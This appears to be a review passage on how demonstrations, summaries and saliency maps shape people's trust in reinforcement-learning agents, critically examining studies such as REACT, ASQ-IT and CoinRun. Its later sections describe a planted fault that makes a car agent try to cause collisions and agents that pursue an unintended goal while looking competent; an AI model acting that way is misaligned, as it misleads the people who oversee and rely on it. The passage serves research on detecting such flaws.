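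A result in the 2024 paper favours REACT for mature policies. Altmann and colleagues trained arms for 100,000, 3 million and 5 million steps and let the search vary the target as well as the gripper's starting position, with 30 candidates and 1,000 generations. In the ordinary training set-up, returns improved slightly with more training, from about −1.8 to −1.6, and random positions showed no informative difference between the policies. With REACT's positions, returns became more variable with more training and the median fell. Altmann and colleagues think the longer-trained policies had overfitted, or become too specialised for the training conditions. They compared only one policy at each stage, so this could be a peculiarity of those three. But it suggests that a policy can look uniformly good when only its starting position changes and still have weaknesses that a wider search would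 find.

### What the fidelity score measures

Altmann and colleagues take high fidelity to mean that the demonstrations represent the policy well. They calculate it as

fidelity = Σ (|τ| / L) · | R̄ − r(τ) |,

where r(τ) is the return of a path, L is the combined length of all the paths, and R̄ is the average size of the returns, ignoring minus signs. The score therefore measures how widely the returns are spread, with more weight on longer paths.

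The printed definition of R̄ seems to contain a mistake, because it divides by L, the total number of steps, instead of the number of paths. Three identical runs of ten steps, each with a return of 40, would then have an R̄ of 120/30 = 4 and a fidelity of 36. But the reported fidelity for identical runs from the training start is 0, as the formula gives when R̄ is the average return per path.

With that correction, and with paths of equal length, returns of 40, 40 and 40 have a fidelity of 0. Returns of 40, 40 and −100 have an R̄ of 60 and a fidelity of (20 + 20 + 160)/3, or about 67. So a policy that succeeds every time gets the lowest possible score, however faithfully the demonstrations show it, while one that fails a third of the time gets a high score.

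Ignoring the minus signs would also give the highest score to a policy that always fails, since three returns of −100 have an R̄ of 100 and a fidelity of 200. An ordinary average would give that policy 0, which fits the results for the arm better. Random starts scored 0.11, 1.68 and 0.17 at the three stages of training. Spread would rise and fall like this if the arm failed from most positions at first, from some later and from hardly any at the end. The published numbers probably also involve further scaling. Three successful runs of 4, 8 and 12 steps on the flat grid have returns of 46, 42 and 38, for which the corrected formula gives 2.7, but the reported average for ten random squares on that grid is only 0.36.

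The same three runs show that the score can be above zero even when the agent plays equally well in every run. A flawless agent gets a lower return when it starts farther from the target, so a search can raise fidelity just by choosing starts at different distances.

The zeros in the last column are not evidence against ordinary demonstrations. On the grids, repeated runs from one square are identical, so they have no spread. For the arm, the training start and the evaluation target were at the same point, so the gripper was already at its target.

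A direct test of representativeness would compare the ten demonstrations with the policy's behaviour from every square, or from a large random sample of positions. Altmann and colleagues come close to accepting that fidelity is not such a test. They argue that REACT's paths for the fully trained arm are useful to a viewer, despite their low fidelity score, because they covered a wider part of the workspace than the others. This is reasonable, since a viewer learns more about the arm from ten successes at positions far apart than from ten at positions close together. But if fidelity does not measure what a viewer would learn about a fully trained policy, high fidelity on the grids is weak evidence that a viewer would learn more there.

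### A hypothesis about viewers

Altmann and colleagues did not test REACT on people in either paper. In 2024, they left the demonstrations' usefulness to a human assessor out of scope, reasoning that it depends on the task. In the extension, they present the joint fitness as a way to rely less on human evaluators. They chose the number of demonstrations based on how the search behaved with populations of different sizes, not on how many episodes viewers could take in. The claim that REACT fosters trust by making behaviour more traceable is therefore a hypothesis.

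The two halves of that hypothesis can also conflict, since the flat-grid agent stands still on some squares. If an experiment found that people trusted this agent more after seeing REACT's demonstrations than after seeing an ordinary successful run, that would be a reason to worry about the demonstrations.

Altmann and colleagues use REACT's output to judge trustworthiness. They call the policy for the grid with holes robust because the middle half of the returns from its demonstrations was above zero. But those returns came from squares that the search had picked for being different, so we can't tell from them how often the agent succeeds in general.

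An experiment could test the hypothesis by showing one group of participants demonstrations from the training start, another group demonstrations from random starts, and a third group demonstrations from REACT's starts, for both a good policy and a bad one. Participants would predict what the agent does from new squares and then decide, with money at stake, whether to use it.

### Showing people an agent off its usual paths

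Frost and colleagues tested a related idea by showing one group of people an agent that started from points all over the four-room grid.

Frost and colleagues produce varied starting states differently from REACT. They run the agent in its normal environment and pause it at a random moment. A second program, the exploratory policy, then steers it elsewhere for a fixed number of steps, after which the original policy resumes and the viewer sees what the agent does. Frost and colleagues call these counterfactual states because the viewer sees what the agent would do in a place it normally avoids.

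REACT starts the agent in whatever state the bit string encodes. Frost and colleagues avoid setting states directly because, in many tasks, most states that can be written down can never occur, and a viewer learns nothing useful from them. A state that the agent has reached by legal moves is certainly possible, at least in the training environment.

The two methods also have different targets. Frost and colleagues want the starting states in the demonstrations to be distributed like those the agent will meet in use. If they succeed, and the environment otherwise works the same way, the paths that viewers see will also be distributed like those in use. When the developer doesn't know which states to expect, Frost and colleagues aim for an even spread over all reachable states. When the developer does know something, the exploratory policy can favour the likelier ones. If the demonstrations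 match use, the share of failures among them estimates how often the agent will fail, which the share in a REACT set can't do.

Because their grid was small, Frost and colleagues could write an exploratory policy by hand instead of training one. It covers the reachable squares evenly, so the participants got something close to the best that the method can offer. Several of the ten episodes showed the room where the test took place, yet these participants did hardly better than chance. The varied starts seem to have prevented the other groups' mistake of expecting success everywhere, without giving people an accurate picture of the agent.

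Frost and colleagues' second task was closer to the decision a user faces. Participants saw an agent at a starting point and predicted whether it would succeed or fail from there. One agent could succeed only from the top left room and the other only from the bottom right. All the ordinary episodes began in the top left, but the questions covered all four rooms. Accuracy was 69.0% for the 21 people who had seen varied starts, 64.1% for the 17 who had seen critical states and 63.2% for the 19 who had seen random episodes, with no significant difference. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, always answering "fail" would have been right about 75% of the time, which is better than any group did.

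This is the best available evidence on whether off-path demonstrations teach people where to trust an agent and where not to, which Lee and See call specificity. The result is discouraging, but the groups were small and the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Frost and colleagues also point out that crowd workers have little experience with such agents and little time to study them, and suggest testing developers instead.

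Their method has limits even in principle, which they describe for each type of distribution shift. It should work if only the starting point changes and the agent could have reached the new one in training. It probably won't help if the new starting point was unreachable in training, or if the environment works differently everywhere, for example because every surface is more slippery. If a wall is missing in the new environment, the demonstrations remain useful as long as the agent behaves as though the wall were still there. If the environment works differently in only a few places, viewers can't predict what happens there, but they may be able to predict what the agent does afterwards.

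*Explaining robot policies* (Watkins, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports more favourable results for both kinds of demonstration. When a task had many possible states, people understood the robot's policy more quickly if they saw critical states. When the test conditions differed from the training conditions, exploratory states that the robot would not visit naturally were more effective. These findings suggest choosing the kind of demonstration based on where the agent will work. Everyone who worked on Huang and colleagues' driving study or on Frost and colleagues' experiment is also an author of this paper, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier work. The paper is also about how well people understand what the robot does, so it doesn't establish that exploratory states lead to better decisions about trust.

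### Explaining the best path instead

A more recent method goes in the opposite direction and shows the agent at its best. F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, rank whole paths by importance and explain the top one by showing that the alternatives would have been worse. The importance of each step is

I(s, a) = [ max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a) ] × R(s, a),

where the first factor is the HIGHLIGHTS score. The second, R, measures progress toward the goal. In the version that worked best, it is the agent's estimate of how good the current state is, divided by its estimate for the final state. If the gap between the best and worst action is 10, and the estimates are 40 now and 50 at the end, the step scores 10 × 0.8 = 8. The importance of a path is the average over its steps.

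The method selects the path with the best outcome from the top-ranked paths. At every state along that path, it makes the agent take a different action and then lets the agent continue normally. If all these alternative paths end worse than the original, the viewer has an answer to why the agent took this path rather than another.

F and colleagues tested this in two standard simulations, using runs collected throughout training. In a lunar landing task, the five top-ranked runs had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps, while the five ranked highest by the HIGHLIGHTS score alone averaged 117 and reached the 1,000-step limit. In a task where a two-part pendulum has to swing upward, the two groups took nearly the same number of steps, 68.8 and 70.0 respectively. Every detour from the new method's best path was worse than the original path in both tasks, whereas some detours from the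 best path chosen by HIGHLIGHTS alone were better.

This shows that the formula finds good runs, but the simulation's reward already identifies those, and a path selected for its outcome will tend to beat its alternatives. HIGHLIGHTS was also not designed to find an agent's best episodes. The paper's title refers to "trustworthy" deployment, but the evaluation had no human viewers, and the selected runs could mislead people. An agent that crashes in nine landings out of ten could produce the same good landing as one that never crashes, and the explanation would be equally convincing for both. The best run might not even come from the final version of the agent, because the runs came from all stages of training.

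F and colleagues found the method less informative for a fully trained agent because most of that agent's runs are about equally good. REACT has the same problem with the mature robot-arm policy. Both methods need variation in behaviour, but a policy that is ready for use may vary little until its surroundings change.

### Could edge cases make people too distrustful?

An algorithm that searches for unusual behaviour will probably show failures more often than they occur. Suppose an agent fails when it starts from 4 of the 81 squares on the grid, and REACT's ten demonstrations include three of these failures. A viewer who takes the ten as typical will expect the agent to succeed 70% of the time, when the true figure is 95%. If the viewer succeeds at the task 80% of the time without the agent, they will turn down an agent that would have done better.

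Several earlier results suggest that people react this way. In Huang and colleagues' study, a single wrong action in Pong sharply reduced trust, and Menkes and colleagues' participants gave collisions too much weight. In Sequeira and Gervasio's experiment, showing only an agent's bad moments gave people false expectations of its performance, though so did showing only its good ones.

But the 95% figure assumes that the agent is equally likely to start from any square. If it will start from one of the four bad squares half the time, it will succeed only about half the time, and the viewer is right to reject it. A viewer who has seen it start only from the training square would expect it to always succeed, as many of Frost and colleagues' participants seem to have expected of their agent. The same ten demonstrations can therefore cause too much distrust or prevent overtrust, depending on how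 often the agent will start from the bad squares.

Telling viewers how the algorithm chose the demonstrations, and how often each kind of outcome occurs, would address much of the problem. On the grid, a caption could state that the agent reached the target from 77 of the 81 squares. For larger tasks, a developer could estimate these rates from random starts that resemble those expected in use, and use REACT's episodes to show what the failures look like. Nobody has tested whether viewers would take such a caption into account after watching three failures in a row.

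A caption won't help if the failure could never happen. An agent could be on any square of an open board, but a search over the positions and speeds of cars could easily produce a traffic scene that no sequence of real events leads to. A crash in that scene would lower people's trust for no good reason. Frost and colleagues require the agent to reach each state by legal moves. This rules out such scenes, but also situations that are common on the road and impossible in the simulator.

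## What viewers infer from the examples they see

Someone who has watched ten episodes has seen the agent in only a few of the situations it could meet, and has to guess what it would do in the others. Most of the methods described so far choose examples without a model of how viewers make this guess. But Menkes and colleagues model the viewer as a simple program that learns to imitate the agent, and choose the episodes from which it learns best.

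The two main models of how viewers generalise from examples are imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, the viewer finds the example most similar to the new situation and expects the agent to do the same thing again. In inverse reinforcement learning, the viewer works out from the agent's behaviour which rewards it seems to be pursuing, then expects the action that would best obtain them.

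### Two viewers in a corridor

Imagine a corridor of ten squares, numbered from left to right, with a blue tile on square 2 and a green tile on square 4. Viewers know that the agent is trying to reach one of the two tiles, but not which one. In the first demonstration, the agent starts on square 1 and steps right. In the second, it starts on square 10 and steps left.

Two viewers who have seen the same demonstrations can make opposite predictions about what the policy will do on square 5. A viewer who copies the nearest example expects a step to the right, because square 1 is four squares away and square 10 is five. A viewer who thinks about goals notices that both tiles are to the left of square 5 and expects a step to the left. The second viewer is right in this case.

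The agent's move from square 3 is harder for that viewer to predict. The agent will step left if its goal is the blue tile and right if its goal is the green one, and both demonstrations fit either goal. A single demonstration from square 3 would distinguish the two goals, but demonstrations from squares 6 to 9 would not, because the agent steps left from all of them in either case.

This ambiguity also arises outside corridors. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls inverse reinforcement learning "inherently ill-posed", because infinitely many reward functions may make the same policy optimal. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward never changes which action is best. But the choice between the blue and green tiles changes the prediction on square 3. A similar ambiguity in training can give an agent a goal its designers did not intend.

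Viewers who infer an agent's goal also have to assume that the agent is good at reaching it. Altmann and colleagues' agent stood still on some squares of the flat grid, where a viewer who had correctly inferred its target would have expected it to walk to the target. Frost and colleagues' participants may have made the same mistake when they expected success everywhere. A viewer who predicts behaviour from the nearest example is less likely to make this mistake, provided that a nearby example shows the failure.

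### Teaching people a car's objective

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper by some of the critical-states researchers, describes an attempt to choose examples for viewers who infer goals. A simulated car shares a three-lane road with one other car. Its objective is a weighted sum of five quantities, including its distance from the other car, how hard it accelerates and how much it turns. On an empty stretch of road, a cautious car and an aggressive one behave alike. When the car has to merge into an occupied lane, it either speeds up and cuts in front or brakes and falls in behind, which reveals how it weighs safety against speed.

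The algorithm searches 21,216 traffic situations for the examples that would best teach a viewer the car's true weights. It assumes that the viewer updates by Bayes' rule,

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(example 1 | θ) × P(example 2 | θ) × …,

where θ is a possible set of weights and P(θ) is how likely the viewer thought it was at the start. The algorithm adds the example that most increases the probability of the true weights, and repeats this until no further example helps or it has chosen ten.

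The result depends on P(example | θ) for a human viewer. An exact reasoner would set it to 1 if the path shown is the best path under θ, and to 0 otherwise. Such a reasoner needed only one example here, because every other candidate set of weights led to a slightly different path. People can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues also tried five approximate models. In the most successful model, the viewer rules out a set of weights only if the path it would produce is far enough, on average, from the path shown.

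After exclusions, 161 people from Mechanical Turk watched examples chosen with one of the six models. For each of six new situations, they picked the car's path from four options and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score was the confidence rating, counted as negative if they were wrong. People scored higher with examples from the best approximate model than with the single example from the exact one (p = 0.025). But the researchers picked that model as the best of five after seeing the results, so the p-value overstates the evidence. The other approximate models did little better than the exact one, and the number of examples barely correlated with the score (r = 0.03).

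Even the best model's examples did not significantly beat eight examples from random situations (p = 0.23). Huang and colleagues looked for the reason and found that some examples had done harm. People who had seen the car use only one strategy, such as merging in front, in a type of situation seemed to think it always used that strategy there. When the right answer was to merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging.

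The researchers therefore made the algorithm add examples until it had covered every strategy. People did better with these examples than with random situations (p = 0.049), but the difference would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Covering every strategy with otherwise random examples did not clearly help (p = 0.159). The researchers report p = 0.07 for the overall benefit of coverage, but their test statistic (F = 1.82) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18.

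The evidence that their method improves prediction is therefore weak, and they did not measure reliance. The finding about one-sided examples is better supported, since the number of helpful examples, with misleading ones counted as negative, correlated strongly with people's scores (r = 0.83). Short highlight reels could mislead viewers in the same way, by showing one response to a type of situation and leaving out the other. The finding also suggests that viewers don't only infer objectives. As Huang and colleagues recognise, someone who has seen a car cut in once and expects it to cut in every time is closer to copying what they saw than to inferring an objective.

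### Summaries made for the wrong viewer

If some viewers copy and others infer goals, a summary designed for one kind of viewer may fail with the other. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) first tested this with two programs in place of viewers. One inferred rewards, and the other predicted actions from similar examples. For each program, an algorithm selected the examples that would teach it the most.

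The programs learned policies for three tasks: crossing a grid of coloured tiles, playing Pac-Man on a small board, and treating a simulated HIV patient. In the HIV task, the agent reads six measurements and decides whether to give each of two drugs. With a few exceptions, each program made better predictions from the summary designed for it. For the coloured-grid summaries that the researchers later showed to people, the programs correctly predicted 63% and 91% of unseen actions from their own summaries, but only 20% and 24% from each other's. Guessing would have given 20%.

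The researchers then recruited 147 people through Mechanical Turk for the coloured grid and the HIV task. In the HIV task, the researchers disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements. Each person saw one summary, predicted nine actions in new states and explained how they had made their predictions.

| Task | Described copying | Described inferring a goal | Correct with summary for copiers | Correct with summary for goal-inferrers | Guessing |
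|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 78% | one person | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 15% | 27% | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the HIV task, most people looked for an example with similar measurements, and those with the summary designed for copying made significantly better predictions (p < 0.001), with about one more correct answer out of nine. In the coloured grid, where most explanations were too vague to classify, the choice of summary made no significant difference (p = 0.24).

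The HIV result may not be due to matching alone. The summary for copiers showed 12 separate states, while the other showed four sequences of three consecutive states, which probably gave people less variety to compare with. The nine questions people answered also favoured matching somewhat. The two programs gained an average of 30 percentage points from a matched summary over all unseen states, but 39 points on those questions.

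In the coloured grid, how people reasoned seemed to matter more than which summary they saw. Those who described inferring a goal got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for those who described copying (p < 0.001). But people were not assigned a way of reasoning, so those who studied the summary more carefully may have been more likely both to notice a goal and to predict well. Some who looked for a goal inferred the wrong one, such as reaching the centre of the screen, even though they had been told that the agent responded only to the colours of the tiles.

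Lage and colleagues suspect that people copy when a task is unfamiliar, which would explain the difference between the tasks. If so, a developer could choose a summary to suit the task, but this would not help when viewers of the same task reason differently, as they did in the coloured grid. The study found that matching improved prediction in one of the two tasks. It did not measure reliance, and participants never had to decide whether to accept the agent's treatment.

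### Tests between demonstrations

*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) describes a system that tests viewers between demonstrations to gauge how they are reasoning, then uses their answers to decide what to show next.

One of their agents is a delivery robot that loses 1 point for every step and 3 for crossing mud. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, a viewer can infer that the penalty for mud is at least 2 points. If it then crosses another patch because avoiding it would take four extra steps, the viewer can infer that the penalty is at most 4. The viewer then has to predict the robot's path in a new place. A viewer who predicts a long detour has overestimated the penalty. The system shows the correct path, then gives another demonstration aimed at the mistake, followed by another test. If the viewer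 fails that test too, the system continues with tests and corrections until the viewer gets one right.

To choose these demonstrations, the system keeps a large set of guesses about what the viewer believes, each consisting of a possible set of rewards and a weight. After a demonstration, the system assumes the viewer understood it and lowers the weight of guesses that conflict with it. When the viewer gives a wrong answer, the system lowers the weight of guesses that conflict with that answer, so it can detect that the viewer did not understand.

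Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people online, removed two, and compared three groups of 68. One group saw only demonstrations chosen in advance, another also took tests and saw the correct answers, and the third got the full system with its extra demonstrations and repeated tests. The median number of demonstrations and tests combined was the same in every group. Everyone learned about two agents, the delivery robot and one that could pick up a skateboard to travel with a smaller penalty. They then predicted each agent's path in six new situations.

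Lee and colleagues scored each prediction by its regret, the difference in reward between the agent's path and the predicted one. Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone and 0.24 with the full system, which is 43% lower (p = 0.027). The group with tests but no extra demonstrations averaged 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. Most of the benefit came from the harder skateboard task, where the full system reduced regret from 0.62 to 0.33 (p = 0.014). The averages imply a reduction from about 0.22 to 0.15 for the delivery robot.

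This is the clearest improvement in prediction among the studies of teaching by demonstration. But regret is a lenient measure, because it ignores a wrong prediction if the predicted behaviour is as good as the actual behaviour. If two routes around the mud are equally long, a viewer who predicts that the robot will pass on the left scores zero regret when it passes on the right, even though someone standing on the right would be surprised.

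People who had learned more did not report understanding more (p = 0.41). In the skateboard task, the group that took tests without extra demonstrations rated its system less usable (2.64 out of 5) than the group that took no tests did (3.21, p = 0.006). Lee and colleagues suspect that people get frustrated when they learn they have misunderstood something and get no further help.

Participants never chose whether to use either agent, so the experiment does not show whether better predictions lead to better decisions about when to rely on an agent. The task was also easier than understanding a black-box policy, because Lee and colleagues told participants which features of the environment affected the reward, and the agents always took the best path. A neural network may fall short of the best path in ways that no set of rewards explains, so the system could keep updating its model of the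 viewer without finding a demonstration that helps.

### Starting from what the viewer believes

Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein also choose demonstrations to suit the viewer's current belief, in a short paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They represent the belief as a sample of reward functions that the viewer might still consider possible. The value of showing action a in state s is

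P(a | s, true rewards) / average of P(a | s, R),

where the average is over the reward functions R in the sample. The score is high when the agent is likely to take an action that the viewer does not expect.

Suppose the agent in the corridor wants the blue tile, which is worth 50 points, and loses 1 point per step. On square 3, a step left has a Q-value of 49 and a step right has a Q-value of 47. Under the model, the agent chooses actions with probability proportional to e^Q, so the step left is 88% likely. If the agent wanted the green tile, the step left would be only 12% likely. A viewer who thinks the two goals are equally likely therefore gives the step left a 50% probability, and its score is 0.88/0.5 = 1.76. On square 5, the step left is 88% likely under both goals, so its score is 1. The method therefore favours the demonstration from square 3, which helps the viewer tell which tile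 the agent wants.

HIGHLIGHTS would give the two squares the same score, since the best and worst actions differ by 2 points on both. The squares differ in what the viewer already knows, which the agent's Q-values do not contain.

Choudhury and colleagues report that their demonstrations lead a simulated viewer to more accurate beliefs about a small grid with three goals. They left human studies for later, so they have not measured people's predictions or reliance. The system calculates the viewer's belief only from the demonstrations shown so far. If a real viewer copies the demonstrations, or misunderstands the second one, the calculation will be wrong, and the system cannot detect the error without tests.

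### Letting viewers choose

Viewers can also say what they don't understand. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, found that people formed accurate mental models of an agent faster with interactive teaching than with non-interactive methods, and preferred it. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the study, people could request particular demonstrations, and combining these with demonstrations chosen by the system gave the best results. This suggests that the viewer and the system should both choose demonstrations. However, people who learn faster may not end up making better predictions, and Qian and Unhelkar's abstract reports no result on reliance.

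To request a demonstration, a viewer needs a way to describe it. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) provides menus for this. The viewer specifies how a clip should start and end, and can add a condition that must hold or change in between. For example, a viewer could request clips in which a car on a motorway starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The system translates the request into a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for describing events in time, and searches a library of recordings for matching clips. It treats the agent as a black box and does not need its Q-values.

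In a first study, 38 people with no background in logic matched requests to videos and written descriptions. They beat chance on all six questions and answered four of them correctly about 90% of the time. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the added condition. Participants also wanted to see how the car reacted to obstacles and emergency vehicles, which they could not request through the menus.

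In the second study, 13 graduate students tried to find a planted fault. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. Then a different policy took over and tried to cause a collision. The students watched two videos of the fault and guessed what triggered it. Eight students then tested their guesses with ASQ-IT, and the other five used up to 40 HIGHLIGHTS clips.

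Four of the eight students who used ASQ-IT had identified the exact trigger by the end, compared with one of the five who watched highlights. Chance could easily produce this difference in such small groups. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 with ASQ-IT and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 with highlights. The highlights group had made better guesses before it started testing them, so its score had more room to fall and less room to rise. The first author sat in on every session and encouraged participants to think aloud, which may have affected how hard they searched.

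The students' comments on the highlights are more informative. The clips concentrated on moments close to crashes and often left out the event that triggered the fault. Three of the five students included the right answer among their guesses but gave it up for a vaguer one. One student said that even 100 videos would not help, because refuting a guess required a different kind of clip.

Amitai and colleagues did not measure reliance or test whether people could predict the car's next action. Finding the trigger is a useful part of prediction, because a person who knows it can say when the car will become dangerous, though not how it will drive the rest of the time.

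### Do people ask only for what they expect?

Viewers who choose the examples may choose ones that can't prove them wrong. In the corridor, a viewer who believes the agent's goal is the blue tile could ask to see the agent start on squares 5, 6 and 7. It would step left every time, and the viewer would grow more confident, although an agent whose goal was the green tile would do the same. To test the belief, the viewer would have to ask to see the agent start on square 3.

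In the ASQ-IT study, Amitai and colleagues report that one student became more confident in a partly correct answer. They attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. But six of the eight students revised their first guess after testing it, and four of those six improved their score. One began with the idea that the car was trying to catch up with faster traffic and ended up identifying the exact trigger. Another, who suspected the correct trigger, asked for clips of the car above another vehicle without specifying a lane, to see whether the lane mattered. Most of the clips returned showed lane 2, so the student had to restrict the request further to test this.

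The participants were graduate students who had taken courses in AI or machine learning, and they knew the agent had a fault. Someone deciding whether to ride in a self-driving car has no such hint and may stop after a few reassuring clips. The evidence therefore shows that people can use requests to correct themselves when they have a reason to, but it is a weak guide to what ordinary users would do.

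Tests like those Lee and colleagues used could help here, because the system chooses the question and the viewer's answer exposes the mistake. The system could also choose examples that cover dangers the viewer never thought to ask about, which may be one reason the mixture worked best in Qian and Unhelkar's study.

Requesting specific clips can mislead even a viewer with no prior opinion. Amitai and colleagues suggest that someone who wants to know how well a Frogger agent crosses the road could ask for clips that start before the road and end before the river. The system returns only clips that match the whole request, so every clip would show a frog that made it across. To see the frogs that got run over, the viewer has to leave the end of the clip unspecified or ask for clips of those deaths.

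## Agents that behave well for the wrong reasons

Viewers can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate footage if the agent plays well in every recording but depends on something that may be missing when people use it. A viewer who has seen only frogs that made it across the road can ask for recordings of the ones that didn't, but that doesn't help in this case.

### Answers at the top of the screen

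In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) deliberately built an agent that played well for the wrong reasons. They used Breakout, a game where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to hit a wall of bricks, and added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of every frame. For one agent, the pixels encoded a strong expert agent's most likely move. For a control agent, they were random. Both agents learned to predict the expert's moves, but the first could get them from the hint pixels, while the control agent had to follow the game. By the end of training, both scored at least as well as human players, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play.

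These agents learned by imitation rather than from a reward, but the experiment is still relevant because it tests whether viewers can tell what a neural network depends on.

Thirty-one students at Oregon State University watched videos of both agents and answered multiple-choice questions, including one about which agent had the more robust strategy. They then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

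| | Can't tell | Agent with real hints | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video alone | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with saliency maps | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

The students also answered a question about what information each agent mainly used. From video alone, 67.7% thought the flawed agent relied on the ball. With saliency maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels.

The students' mistake about the ball is stronger evidence that accurate footage can mislead than their judgements of robustness. When asked about robustness after watching the plain video, 15 students chose the flawed agent and 11 the control agent, a difference that guessing could easily produce. But 21 of the 31 believed that the flawed agent relied on the ball, while only 13 believed this of the control agent, which had no useful hints to follow. Their belief was partly right, since the flawed agent attended to both the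 ball and the hints in some frames.

The evidence that the maps helped is weaker. Every student saw the maps on a second viewing, after they had learned from the questions what to look for, and no group watched the plain videos twice. The control agent gained seven votes, but Greydanus and colleagues report only the totals, not how many students changed their minds. If seven switched to the control agent and none switched away, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.016). If nine switched to it and two switched away, p rises to 0.065. Even with the maps, 13 students did not pick the control agent.

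### What a saliency map can support

To make the maps, Greydanus and colleagues blurred a small patch of the frame and measured how much the network's output changed:

S = ½ Σ (zᵢ − zᵢ′)²,

where zᵢ is the score the network gives to action i before turning the scores into probabilities, and zᵢ′ is the score after the blurring. If blurring the hints changes the scores of three actions from 4, 1 and 1 to 2, 2 and 2, then S is ½ × (4 + 1 + 1) = 3. A patch that makes no difference to the scores has an S of 0.

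When Huber and colleagues added saliency maps to highlight reels, the maps did little to improve viewers' choices. They may have worked better here because the flaw involved a fixed row of pixels that had nothing to do with the game. The researchers also knew the right answer because they had planted the hints.

Researchers usually don't know in advance what an agent's behaviour depends on. Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent that beat the built-in Pong opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent by learning a precise routine that works because the game is predictable. That is plausible, but the map alone can't confirm it. Changing how the opponent moves would test it directly.

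In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how often researchers run such tests. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 of them. Forty of the claims were explanations of the agent's behaviour, and only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of this kind on agents they had trained themselves, using versions of the games that they could edit. A popular claim is that Breakout agents learn to aim at a gap in the bricks, because a ball that gets through can bounce along the top of the wall and score quickly. The maps do highlight such gaps. If the agent had learned to recognise gaps in general, the highlighting should follow the gap wherever it goes. But when they shifted the bricks sideways, the gap became less salient on the left and more salient on the right.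 The claim about aiming doesn't explain why the highlighting depended so heavily on location.

In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues changed the score display in four ways, for example by fixing the number or making it count down. These changes worsened the agent's performance by different amounts, while the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The maps correctly indicated that the display mattered, but they did not show how the agent would respond to a change in it.

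Enemies also seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. Measurements over 1,000 frames did not support this. Salience correlated modestly with distance in the expected direction for one of the five enemies (r = −0.275) and more weakly in the opposite direction for another (r = 0.119). Moving the enemies closer or farther away had no significant effect on their salience.

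Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for explaining behaviour. This undermines the story about aiming at gaps more than it undermines the students' answer about the hints. Blurring the hints changes the network's output, which is what the map measures. But that change doesn't show that the agent would play badly without the hints. Part of it may also occur because a blurred frame is unlike anything the agent saw in training. Scrambling the hints and checking the agent's score would settle whether the agent needs them to play well.

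### The agent that ran right

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a similar flaw can arise without anyone planting it, even when the reward is correct. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. The levels varied during training, but the coin was always at the right end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

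Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one the reward was meant to teach. The training levels fit both "get the coin" and "go right", just as the demonstrations in the corridor fit both the blue tile and the green one. A viewer of these levels sees the agent collect coin after coin. A thousand more clips from them would not show which goal it has, because an agent with either goal would behave the same way in all of them.

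The footage therefore misleads because it contains no level where the two goals lead to different behaviour. A single clip of the agent running past a coin within easy reach would supply the missing evidence. A search like REACT's for edge cases could find such a level only if it varied the coin's position.

Even clips with the coin moved can be hard to interpret. In a follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent still got the coin in 59.13% of such levels. A simple program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and dropping right got it in 55.50%, so most of the agent's successes probably came from running into coins on its way. Someone who watched ten clips would see about six successes and could easily think that the agent was aiming for the coin but was clumsy. To avoid this mistake, they would need clips where the coin is well off the agent's route, or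 the simple program's success rate for comparison.

Developers can prevent the error in training if they know what to vary. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure, then trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. That agent could find coins anywhere. However, a little variety is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, placing the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

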